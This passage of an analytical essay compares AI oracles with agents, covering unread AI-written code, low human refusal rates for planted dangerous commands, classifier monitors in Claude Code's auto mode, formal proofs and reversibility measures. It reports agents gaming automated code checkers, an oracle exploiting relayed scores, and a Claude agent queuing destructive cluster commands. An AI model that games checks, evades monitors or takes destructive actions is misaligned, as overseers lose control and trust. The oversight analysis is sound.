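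This account also produces a counterexample among AIs that only answer questions. Without access to any environment, an agentic oracle could try twenty approaches to a mathematical problem, judge each one, drop nineteen and return a proof. Each step depends on results that no person has seen, but the oracle outputs only an answer.

Wang proves that a caller doesn't need the agentic oracle if its complete workings are available as a program that queries a stationary oracle. The caller can run that program and relay every query to the stationary oracle. The actions and their effects on the environment then follow the same probabilities, and the results are equally good. Wang admits that the condition is often unrealistic, because commercial agents rely on private tools and memory that a caller can't reproduce.

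Relaying can also be expensive. A stationary oracle remembers nothing between queries, so the caller may have to send it the whole history each time. Suppose each of n attempts adds b tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and every new step requires the full record. The input that has to be processed is:

agent that remembers: n × b

caller who resends everything: b × n(n + 1)/2

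For 150 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the agent processes 150,000 tokens and the relay processes about 11.3 million, or 75 times as many. This ratio assumes that the agent can reuse remembered tokens at no cost. If reusing a token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one, the relay costs about nine times as much as the agent.

### The person who carries the scores

Wang's result supports an objection to distinguishing agents from oracles by whether they act on results no person has seen. A researcher could run each experiment an oracle proposes and tell it the score. The same equation would describe this loop and an agent's, and the experiments could be the same too. According to the objection, if the agent's loop is dangerous, the researcher's slower loop must be dangerous as well.

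Having a researcher relay each attempt and its result for an AI that only answers questions might not be much slower than letting an agent run the experiments itself. If each attempt takes 30 minutes on one processor and we ignore scoring time, an agent can make 48 attempts a day and finish 150 in about three days. A researcher who works eight hours a day can relay 16 a day, so 150 attempts would take nearly two working weeks.

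The relayed loop would also allow gaming that depends on scores. To find the right answers to five test questions, an oracle would need six scores, one for its original answers and one after each of five changes, and a researcher could relay them all in a morning.

A researcher who compares the proposals might notice that the twelfth is the eleventh with a different random setting, or that two sets of answers differ in one place. The researcher could then stop the series, or round the scores before passing them on, so that changing one answer would rarely change the reported score. Software could do the rounding and some of the comparing, but a person may also recognise a trick that nobody thought to program a check for. All this depends on reading the proposals with some care, which is hard to sustain across 150 of them.

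The objection therefore refutes the claim of a difference in kind. An agent that runs a single command acts on no unseen result, while an oracle can act on many within its own reasoning, or on results passed on by a person who doesn't understand them. It is still worth limiting the number of steps a system takes before somebody understands what it has done, especially when its score is easy to game. That number is one if a researcher studies each proposal before running it, but 150 if the researcher pastes in 150 scores and runs 150 programs without reading them, even though the AI only answers questions.

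## Code that people run without reading it

A researcher who runs 150 of an oracle's programs without reading them is in arrangement 3. A program is an unusual kind of answer because it does the same thing whether or not the person running it has read or understood it. If the oracle instead advises the researcher in plain English to use fewer training examples, the researcher has to understand the advice to follow it, and someone who misunderstands it will do something else.

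This makes unread code the hardest case for anyone who thinks a new kind of danger begins with execution. The argument against them goes like this:

1. What a program does depends on its contents and on the machine that runs it, whatever the person who starts it believes.
2. Someone who hasn't read a program can't refuse it because of what it would do.
3. So the AI decides what happens, and the person decides only whether anything happens.
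4. A person who decides only that adds nothing to safety.
5. So running unread code is execution with a person pressing the key.

### What the person still decides

Premise 1 describes how computers work, and it removes most of what was left of Austin's break between words and physical causes. A researcher must still decide to run the program, and usually does so because of a message that comes with it, such as "this trains the model and prints a score". The message is an ordinary answer, which the researcher understands and believes. If it is false, the researcher has started something they didn't agree to.

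To test premise 2, imagine that somebody swaps the sycophancy program for one that also copies the team's private conversations to a public website. A researcher who reads the program would probably notice and refuse. A researcher who doesn't read it would start either version. We can measure what a person's approval contributes by the difference between two chances:

value of approval = chance of refusing a harmful program − chance of refusing a harmless one

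Someone who refuses every fifth program because they are tired scores zero, since they refuse good and bad programs alike. But most people know something about what they run. They may notice that a file is strangely long, or remember that the last three programs from this AI went wrong. So Premise 2 is true of a person with no information, but only roughly true of most others.

Step 3 leaves out the researcher's choice of machine, which determines what the program can reach. Even a malicious program can do little on a spare computer with no network connection and no private files. But whoever sets up a research agent's sandbox makes the same choice, so this protection doesn't depend on the AI being an oracle. A program that a researcher starts on an ordinary laptop can normally open whatever the researcher's own account can open, which may include shared drives and saved passwords. An agent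 in a sealed sandbox can reach none of that. Arrangement 3 can therefore be more dangerous than arrangement 4, even with the same AI and the same program.

The researcher also chooses when to run the code, but that controls only the first step. Once started, a program can wait until midnight, start other programs, or send requests to a language model and run whatever code it returns. In the last case, running the unread file turns the oracle into a research agent without the researcher knowing.

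Finally, the researcher can read the code after running it, and so can colleagues who weren't there. If the researcher finds that the program scored the model wrongly, they can throw away the result and will have lost only a little computing time. Reading the code later helps much less if the program has already published the private conversations. A program can also delete or rewrite its own file before anyone reads it.

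It matters whether somebody has examined a program, but that needn't be the person who runs it. Every day, people run code they haven't read, and they don't think of its authors as acting on their computers. Hardly anyone has read the operating system they use, for example, but other people have read much of it, millions have run the same version, and there is usually a company to complain to. The sycophancy program is different because an AI wrote it for one researcher, who is the first person to run it.

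These objections refute premise 4 as stated, since choosing the machine can add a great deal to safety. They don't justify the distinction between answering and executing. When a person starts a program without reading it, the AI by definition hasn't executed it, but that person may contribute less to safety than whoever set up an agent's sandbox. A rule that allowed oracles and banned agents would permit arrangement 3 on the laptop and forbid arrangement 4 in the sandbox.

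Whether a person understands the code can't separate the two kinds of AI either. An agent can wait for a researcher to read each program before running it, and an oracle's user can run programs without reading any of them. Understanding also comes in degrees, because people skim.

### How carefully people review

How much of arrangement 2 is really arrangement 3 depends on how carefully people check what an AI gives them. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The figure had risen to 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

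A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the commands they approve. If one command in a hundred were unwise, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99% of them. Researchers have to plant unwise commands to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They did programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind its auto mode, an AI that decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. The published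 totals imply these results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone approving 150 attempts at the sycophancy experiment one by one would reach 50 requests a third of the way through.

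In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of requests. If that is also the rate for harmless commands, the testers refused dangerous commands roughly 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones. This estimate is crude because the two rates come from different people. The testers may also have been unusually careless, since a bad command could not have harmed any project of their own. But they only had to recognise that a command was dangerous, which is much easier than following a program of several hundred lines. A request to run a file called "train.py" doesn't show the person the program it will run.

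People pay more attention to plans than to commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is usually about what the user wants to achieve, whereas a command may mean little to anyone who isn't a programmer. This fits a broader division of labour. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as what code to write and which commands to run.

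A typical user approves the aim and leaves the AI to write the program. In a sycophancy experiment, the user might choose the model and the tests while Claude chooses the training examples. The user's approval is informed in a sense, but it doesn't cover much of what will happen on the computer.

Even attentive people who make decisions themselves may be following the AI's lead. For Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some choices in the analysis had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts took that option 86% of the time. They would have picked some of these options anyway, but because the assignment was random, the agent can't have got this result by recommending the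 better option.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. But they lose the chance to refuse an action before it runs, and an interruption comes too late for a command that does its damage at once.

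Many users have also approved programs that the AI hasn't written yet. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking them first. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing every command, because the AI can put any instruction into a Python program.

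The amount of text is part of the reason. On average, each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take 12 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. In sessions where users seemed expert in the task, and so were best able to judge the work, each prompt produced about 3,200 words, about five times the 600 for novices.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and used the experiment with testers to justify replacing permission requests with the classifier. They also cover programmers in general, and alignment researchers may be more careful. But the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what one would expect of anyone doing a repetitive task, such as approving 150 requests in a research run.

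### What a careful reader can miss

A researcher who reads every line of a program has to find out what it will do to the computer and the data on it, and whether its result will mean what it seems to mean. The result can be misleading even if every line is correct. For example, suppose the user's false belief comes in the last sentence of every training conversation. The model might learn to contradict last sentences, and do well on tests with the same layout, without becoming any more honest.

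Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors of this second sort will be harder to find in an AI's research than in a person's, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. They count writing code for an experiment as crisp and working out what a result implies as fuzzy. But they add that tasks that look crisp involve many judgement calls, such as how to build a test environment and how to present what happened in it. How to arrange those training conversations is one such call.

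They give five reasons why reviewers will miss more. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people don't notice. Suppose an AI's programs contain 100 faults, of which reviewers would notice 90. Training that penalises noticed faults might remove 88 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The programs now contain only 12 faults, but reviewers catch just two of them, a sixth instead of nine tenths. Because they find almost nothing wrong, they may conclude that review is working well.

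Their second reason is that an AI makes mistakes a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" in an experiment on whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. The model being tested could see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer checking the calculations would have no particular reason to think about file names. The same leak could happen through cues too subtle for any person to check, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text.

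Two further reasons concern whole bodies of research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training, so ten experiments by ten copies may provide much less evidence than ten independent experiments. Agents also produce a lot of work, which makes the connections between results harder to trace and pressures reviewers to hurry.

The fifth reason is that research on aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments no person can follow. This reason hardly applies to a program that fine-tunes a two-billion-parameter model, but it would apply to the cancer protein whose shape nobody could confirm.

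Reading a program is therefore a better way to learn what it will do than whether its result can be trusted. Researchers in most fields can accept this because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't safely learn from mistakes this way, since people could release a system wrongly judged safe before anyone finds the error. The AI doesn't have to execute anything for this to happen. If an oracle proposed the badly arranged conversations, a researcher who read the program and ran it could be misled just as badly.

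### Asking another model to read it

If people won't read the code, another AI can, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic describes a classifier that examines an action before it takes effect. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is supposed to assess the program itself, which a person shown a one-line request wouldn't see. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. The developers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and in their tests it did worse when it could read them. By contrast, a researcher who runs a program without reading it has seen the agent's explanation but not the code.

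The classifier did worse on real cases than on the planted commands. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. It seems to be easier for an AI to detect danger than to work out what a particular person would have agreed to, which a person in between is supposed to know.

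The classifier is much better than a tired person at checking actions, but it may be worse than an alert one. Its developers wrote that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. They later strengthened it, and the share it missed in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

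A classifier can decide whether a program may run, but it doesn't help the researcher understand the program. Agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote short papers that also addressed this problem. Before training began, each paper explained a method in ordinary language, covering its motivation, training objective, data source and settings, and at least five earlier works. The system then froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its account after seeing the score.

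Two automatic checks followed. One AI read the code and rejected any method that broke the rules, such as by using test data. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code, so the agent had to apply again if it edited a line. The scoring program rejected unapproved code.

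This gives a person a manageable amount to read. Reading the papers for all 1,601 methods would take about 270 hours at ten minutes each, a third of the time needed for the full records at half an hour each. A researcher could learn from a paper's data section that a method uses conversations the team promised to keep private, and reject it without looking at any code. If the paper is accurate, a researcher can also make an informed decision to approve a method without reading its program.

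Readers then have to rely on the AI that compares the paper with the code. It decides which differences are material, and readers never learn about the ones it considers trivial. The AI that checked the code against the rules was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, which is the situation Bowkis and colleagues warn about. If each checker misses one fault in ten, two independent checkers would together miss only one in a hundred, but two that miss the same faults would still miss one in ten.

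Some of the agents caught cheating had tried to exploit this process. One agent trying to make its training data imitate a sycophancy test reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

Laboratories can reduce these problems by using a different developer's model as the checker and having people compare a random sample of papers with the code. Checking 30 papers would take a few days. It wouldn't reveal a rare trick, but it would show whether the papers are generally accurate, which people need to know before relying on the rest.

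### Asking for a proof

A machine-checked proof seems better than a second opinion. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. The AI writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. A proof checker, which is a small, well-tested program, then rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. An AI that makes things up does little harm, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the AI has to try again. The checker also works as well after 50 requests as after one, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is or which model it is.

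The old objection was that such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

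EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs that feed input to the libraries. The proofs show that, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, these programs will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. That excludes a large class of security holes, but it doesn't show that a library for reading images displays the right picture.

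Proofs about AI-written code can also be valid and worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three ways they can fail:

- The checker may reject the proof.
- The checker may accept it although the proof has no connection to the specification people wrote. An automatic test can look for this by checking whether the program's promises mention anything defined there.
- The proof may be connected to a specification that doesn't express what people wanted. An extreme example is a condition that every number satisfies, so that any program at all would meet it.

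A simple automatic test won't catch the last kind of failure, because somebody has to understand the specification and compare it with the purpose. The software that a proof relies on can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a verified version of the compression program zlib on a large number of test inputs. This exposed a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the system used for the proof. The proof about zlib was based on the assumption that this software worked correctly.

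With a proof, therefore, a researcher can read the specification instead of the program. This can save a lot of work, since the specification might be ten lines instead of a thousand, and it would stay the same when the AI rewrote the program. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the need for such assurance to the gap that AI agents leave in people's understanding of their programs. A proof fills that gap only for the properties that somebody thought to specify.

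For the sycophancy experiment, useful specifications might require the program to change files in only one folder, open no network connections and never read the test data. With those guarantees, a researcher could approve the program without reading it and still know a good deal about what might happen. But a sandbox can enforce the first two more easily, and the program would have to run on a graphics processor, which none of these library proofs was intended to cover. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "this training makes the model more honest". That is an empirical question, and people run the experiment because they can't deduce the answer.

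Proofs should make unread code much safer to run, because they are strongest at showing what a program does to the computer, though reading the code also works fairly well for that. They are weakest at showing what the result means, so they won't do much about the errors that most concern Bowkis and colleagues.

### Two legal tests of who decided

Courts and regulators have already had to rule on when software's advice counts as the decision. The EU Court of Justice did so in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. SCHUFA gives people a score for how likely they are to repay a debt, and banks use it when deciding whether to lend. An applicant rejected by a bank asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that its clients made the decisions.

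EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges also thought that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank couldn't, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

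The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a different test to software that advises clinicians. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on it. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA advises developers to explain the software's logic and data in plain language, much as Chen and colleagues required of their agents. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because clinicians wouldn't have time for a review.

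The European test depends on how much people actually rely on the output, while the American one depends on whether they could check it. Neither law is about research experiments, but applied by analogy to unread code, they lead to different conclusions.

| Case | Does the person rely heavily on the AI? | Could the person check the basis? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher reads the program and then runs it | Not necessarily | Yes |
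| The researcher runs a readable program unread | Yes | Yes, given time |
| The researcher reads a short paper that another AI has compared with the code | Yes, on the AI that compared them | Partly |
| Somebody mixes proteins from a DNA sequence that no one can assess | Yes | No |

An oracle whose programs people run without reading has made the decision under the European test, even if a person starts each program. The same program is still advice under the American test if users can read the code and have time to do so. A developer could meet that condition by attaching source code that no user ever opens, so the European test is the better guide for unread code.

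The European test also has a weakness if people apply it by counting approvals, because a researcher who checks every program from a very good oracle will approve nearly all of them, and so will a researcher who checks none. To tell the two apart, a laboratory could adapt the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally add a harmless program with an obvious fault to the queue and record how often researchers refuse it. If they almost never do, the laboratory should run the oracle's programs in the same sandbox, and with the same permissions, as it would an agent's.

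## Whether reversibility marks the line

A sandbox protects people mainly because they can wipe it, regardless of who wrote or started the program that went wrong. So perhaps the important distinction is between what people can undo and what they can't, and an AI's answers and commands could fall on either side of it.

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised asking an oracle for reversible solutions that people can check. That advice would have little point if an answer could never lead to permanent harm.

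### What has to come back

An action is reversible if people can afterwards restore the earlier state, in the respects that matter, at acceptable cost. To apply this definition, somebody has to decide which features must be restored, how likely restoration must be, how soon it must happen and how much it may cost. Suppose a training run overwrites the small model, but the team has a copy on another disk. Unless that disk has failed too, the team can restore every number in the model within ten minutes at almost no cost. It can't recover the electricity the run used, but that doesn't matter. In other cases ten minutes, or a day, is too long to wait, as when a hospital has to go a night without its records.

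Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly after an AI agent has used a software tool. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first requirement, but the third still fails if an outsider has read a leaked file.

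Most actions fall somewhere between perfectly reversible and hopeless, so Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples here are from alignment research.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing | The agent reads a score. |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved state | The agent overwrites a model that has a backup. |
| Compensable | A further step that gets close enough, at a known and limited cost | The agent books a processor, and cancelling incurs a small fee. |
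| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | The agent locks a colleague out of a server. |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | The agent publishes private conversations. |

An undo command may fail to reverse an action, or may erase other work along with it. In one experiment, an agent edited a paragraph of a file and someone later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the file versions kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged, with the agent's edit still in it. In another experiment, reopening a closed browser tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

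Agreeing on which class a tool belongs to is also hard. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and matched the draft label for only 75 of 148 tools. The sample contained all 31 tools with the draft label "restorable", yet Sufi gave that label to just two tools. Many of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen something, or about who could do the restoring. The answers depend on the particular workplace and can't be determined from a tool's name.

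### How researchers have measured it

Researchers were trying to measure reversibility before language models became agents, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, give a definition that leaves room for chance:

degree of reversibility within K steps = the highest chance, whatever the agent does next, of being back in the same state within K steps

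Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them, shows why K matters. In one position that Grinsztajn and colleagues describe, the player needs at least 17 moves to undo a single push against a wall, so the push is irreversible when K is 10 but fully reversible when K is 20.

Computing this exactly would take a lot of planning, so they estimate it from the order of events. They train a network to predict which of two moments from the agent's experience came first. If the network is nearly always right, the agent has probably crossed a point of no return between them, because the two moments almost never occur in the opposite order. They prove that the resulting estimate is at least half the agent's real chance of returning, given how it usually behaves, so an estimate of 0.01 means the chance is at most 2%. In a small simulated garden where stepping on grass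 spoils it for good, an agent that rejected any action with an estimate below 0.2 learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training.

Later work found weaknesses in this method. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that it compares only moments close together in time, so it can miss a return that takes longer, and that it applies one threshold to every situation. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the example of an object that has fallen on the floor, out of a robot's reach. Each moment now looks exactly like the next, so the network can't use the order of events to tell an object at rest from one that is lost. They instead use a simulator that saves the current state, searches for a way back, and then restores the saved state so that the test changes nothing. Nobody can run this test on a leak of private data, because the files on the agent's computer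 look the same afterwards and the copies are on computers that the simulator doesn't cover.

These measures tell an agent whether it can get back, but not how much it has lost if it can't. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage agents from doing needless damage while they carry out a task. The obvious approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent makes the earlier state unreachable. But breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred, and an agent that has broken one has no reason to be careful with the rest. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at everything the agent could still have brought about:

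penalty = average, over all possible states, of how much harder each has become to reach

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible arrangements. While all three are whole, an agent can still reach all eight, because it can break any of them. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875. These figures leave out the option of counting arrangements as partly lost when they take longer to reach. The penalty now grows with the damage, though not in proportion to it. It also treats every arrangement as equally important, so an heirloom vase counts the same as a cheap one.

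"Harder to reach" also needs a comparison, and choosing one is awkward. If the comparison is with the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, the agent takes a dish of sushi from a diner who is about to eat it, because eating it can't be undone. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never did anything, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back to break, as it would have done without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and they look ahead for delayed effects. With this method, their agents avoided both mistakes in small test worlds. Restoring a file over a colleague's later edit is much the same error as taking away the sushi, because the agent treats somebody else's change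 as damage to repair.

A penalty on irreversible actions still lets an agent take them when the reward is large enough, which matters because some tasks require them. A rule that refuses such actions outright can make agents worse at their tasks, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *POLAR* with language models that handle simulated customer service. Before an agent changes a record, their software looks for a series of steps that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1, gives the series the score of its lowest-scoring step, and refuses the change if the result is below 0.8. With airline bookings, one small model's average score for completing tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.47. But results improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and type of work, and the strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. One possible reason is that a competent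 agent's irreversible actions are mostly ones the customer asked for. Kang and colleagues note that their score measures whether people could recover from an action, not whether the action is safe or authorised.

### Answers and commands on both sides

Cases from alignment research fill all four combinations.

| | People can undo it | People can't undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answer** | The AI forecasts that a recipe will close half the gap. It corrects the forecast the next day, before anybody has used it. | The AI explains a new way to strip the safeguards from published models. People who have learned the method can't unlearn it. |
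| **Execution** | The AI trains the small model in a sandbox, and somebody deletes it afterwards. | The AI deletes the only copy of the team's results, or sends a private conversation to an outside address. |

So reversibility can't separate all execution from all answering, and it doesn't support the claim of a difference in kind. A dangerous answer is harder to take back than a failed experiment in a sandbox, because an answer changes what somebody knows and no backup can remove knowledge from a person's memory. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A researcher who asks an oracle a question isn't an outsider, but the depositors who read its forecast of a bank run are.

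The forecast in the table counts as reversible only because we chose to disregard the researcher's memory of the wrong number. That memory is harmless if nobody has acted on the number.

The classification of each case also depends on the circumstances. Deleting the team's results is reversible if somebody copied them first. An AI does little further damage by repeating a way of stripping safeguards that every specialist already knows. Reversibility is more useful in practice than a fixed distinction between answers and commands because people can often create it. A laboratory can require a backup before any command that deletes data. With answers, it can usually do no more than have one person read them before everybody else does, to limit how many people learn something they can't unlearn.

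### What being able to undo a mistake is worth

Suppose a research run is worth 10 if it goes well but has a 5% chance of doing harm that costs 100. If nobody can undo the harm, the expected value of the run is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose people can undo the harm, and that they notice it in time 90% of the time. When they do, the total loss is only 2, including the repair. The expected value is then:

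0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100) = 8.91

Being able to undo the harm nearly doubles the value of the run. If people never notice the harm, the value falls back to 4.5, the same as if it couldn't be undone. With these numbers, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that people notice the harm adds 0.49 to the value, so a team with excellent backups but poor monitoring gains very little from the backups.

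Reversibility can also determine whether a run should go ahead. If the harm caused a loss of 300 instead of 100, an irreversible run would have an expected value of −5.5 and the team should refuse it. A reversible run, with the same 90% chance of noticing the harm and the same loss of 2 after a repair, would have an expected value of 7.91.

In a 1974 economics paper, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it untouched. They showed that if development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, the expected benefits of developing now must exceed the expected costs by at least the value of keeping the choice open. They called this value "quasi-option value", and it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

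Publishing a model poses a similar problem. Suppose that publication is worth 10 if the model is sound and costs 100 if it isn't, with the same 5% chance of trouble. Publishing today has an expected value of 4.5, which looks like a good reason to publish. But if a month of tests would reveal for certain whether the model is sound, the team could wait and publish only a sound one:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

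The month of tests is worth 5, so the team should wait unless it would lose more than that by delaying. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting has no value. The team would also have little reason to wait if it could withdraw the model with little loss and was sure to spot trouble at once, because it could then learn from the release itself.

By this reasoning, irreversibility counts against an action but doesn't rule it out. A cure for a disease may be well worth an irreversible decision, and a delay can also permanently harm the people who needed the cure this year. How much irreversibility counts depends on how much people expect to learn, which will differ between two experiments run by the same agent. The reasoning therefore doesn't support a single line with all the forbidden actions on one side.

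### What Claude Code blocks, and the 0.8% figure

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user and is meant to block those that are, in Anthropic's words, "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", Anthropic wants the classifier to stop the agent from deleting branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared server, because the deletion would be irreversible. Most actions don't reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and it lets the agent edit files inside the project's folder because the version control system keeps a history that people can review.

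In one case inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes on a large part of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Teams usually save a model's progress at intervals, so they might have recovered some of that work, but repeating the rest would have been expensive.

The default settings contain more than twenty blocking rules in four groups, and only one group is mainly about irreversible loss. That group covers overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending internal data outside. The other groups cover weakening security, trusting code or services from unknown sources, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. Several of these actions are easy to reverse. Somebody can remove an unauthorised login key or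 switch a log back on in a minute, once they know about it. But disabling a log makes it less likely that anyone will know, which is probably a better reason to block the command than any difficulty in reversing it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code in its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 52 unwanted actions in its other test came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. These tests measure how well the classifier finds actions that users wouldn't want, not how well it tells reversible actions from irreversible ones. The two can differ because a user may want an irreversible action or object to a reversible one.

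Anthropic later graded flagged sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scored 10. The scale combines how bad the harm is with whether people can undo it, so a severe but temporary failure, such as a night without hospital records, has no obvious place on it.

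The best-known figure about agents and irreversibility comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude classified a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies use Claude, and only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The paper gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

The method limits what the figure can show. The sample counts single tool calls, so a programming job with 300 small edits counts 300 times as much as a job that sends one email. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and the company believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, which is a long time ago given how quickly AI agents change.

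A small share of actions can also be a large share of runs. If a research run takes 100 actions and the irreversible ones are spread evenly, the chance that it includes at least one is:

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as dealing with customers, so the figure for research runs may be much lower. But even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, it doesn't follow that 99.2% of runs are safe to leave alone. About 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's collection have the draft label "irreversible". This is consistent with the 0.8% figure, which covers only what agents did, not everything they could do.

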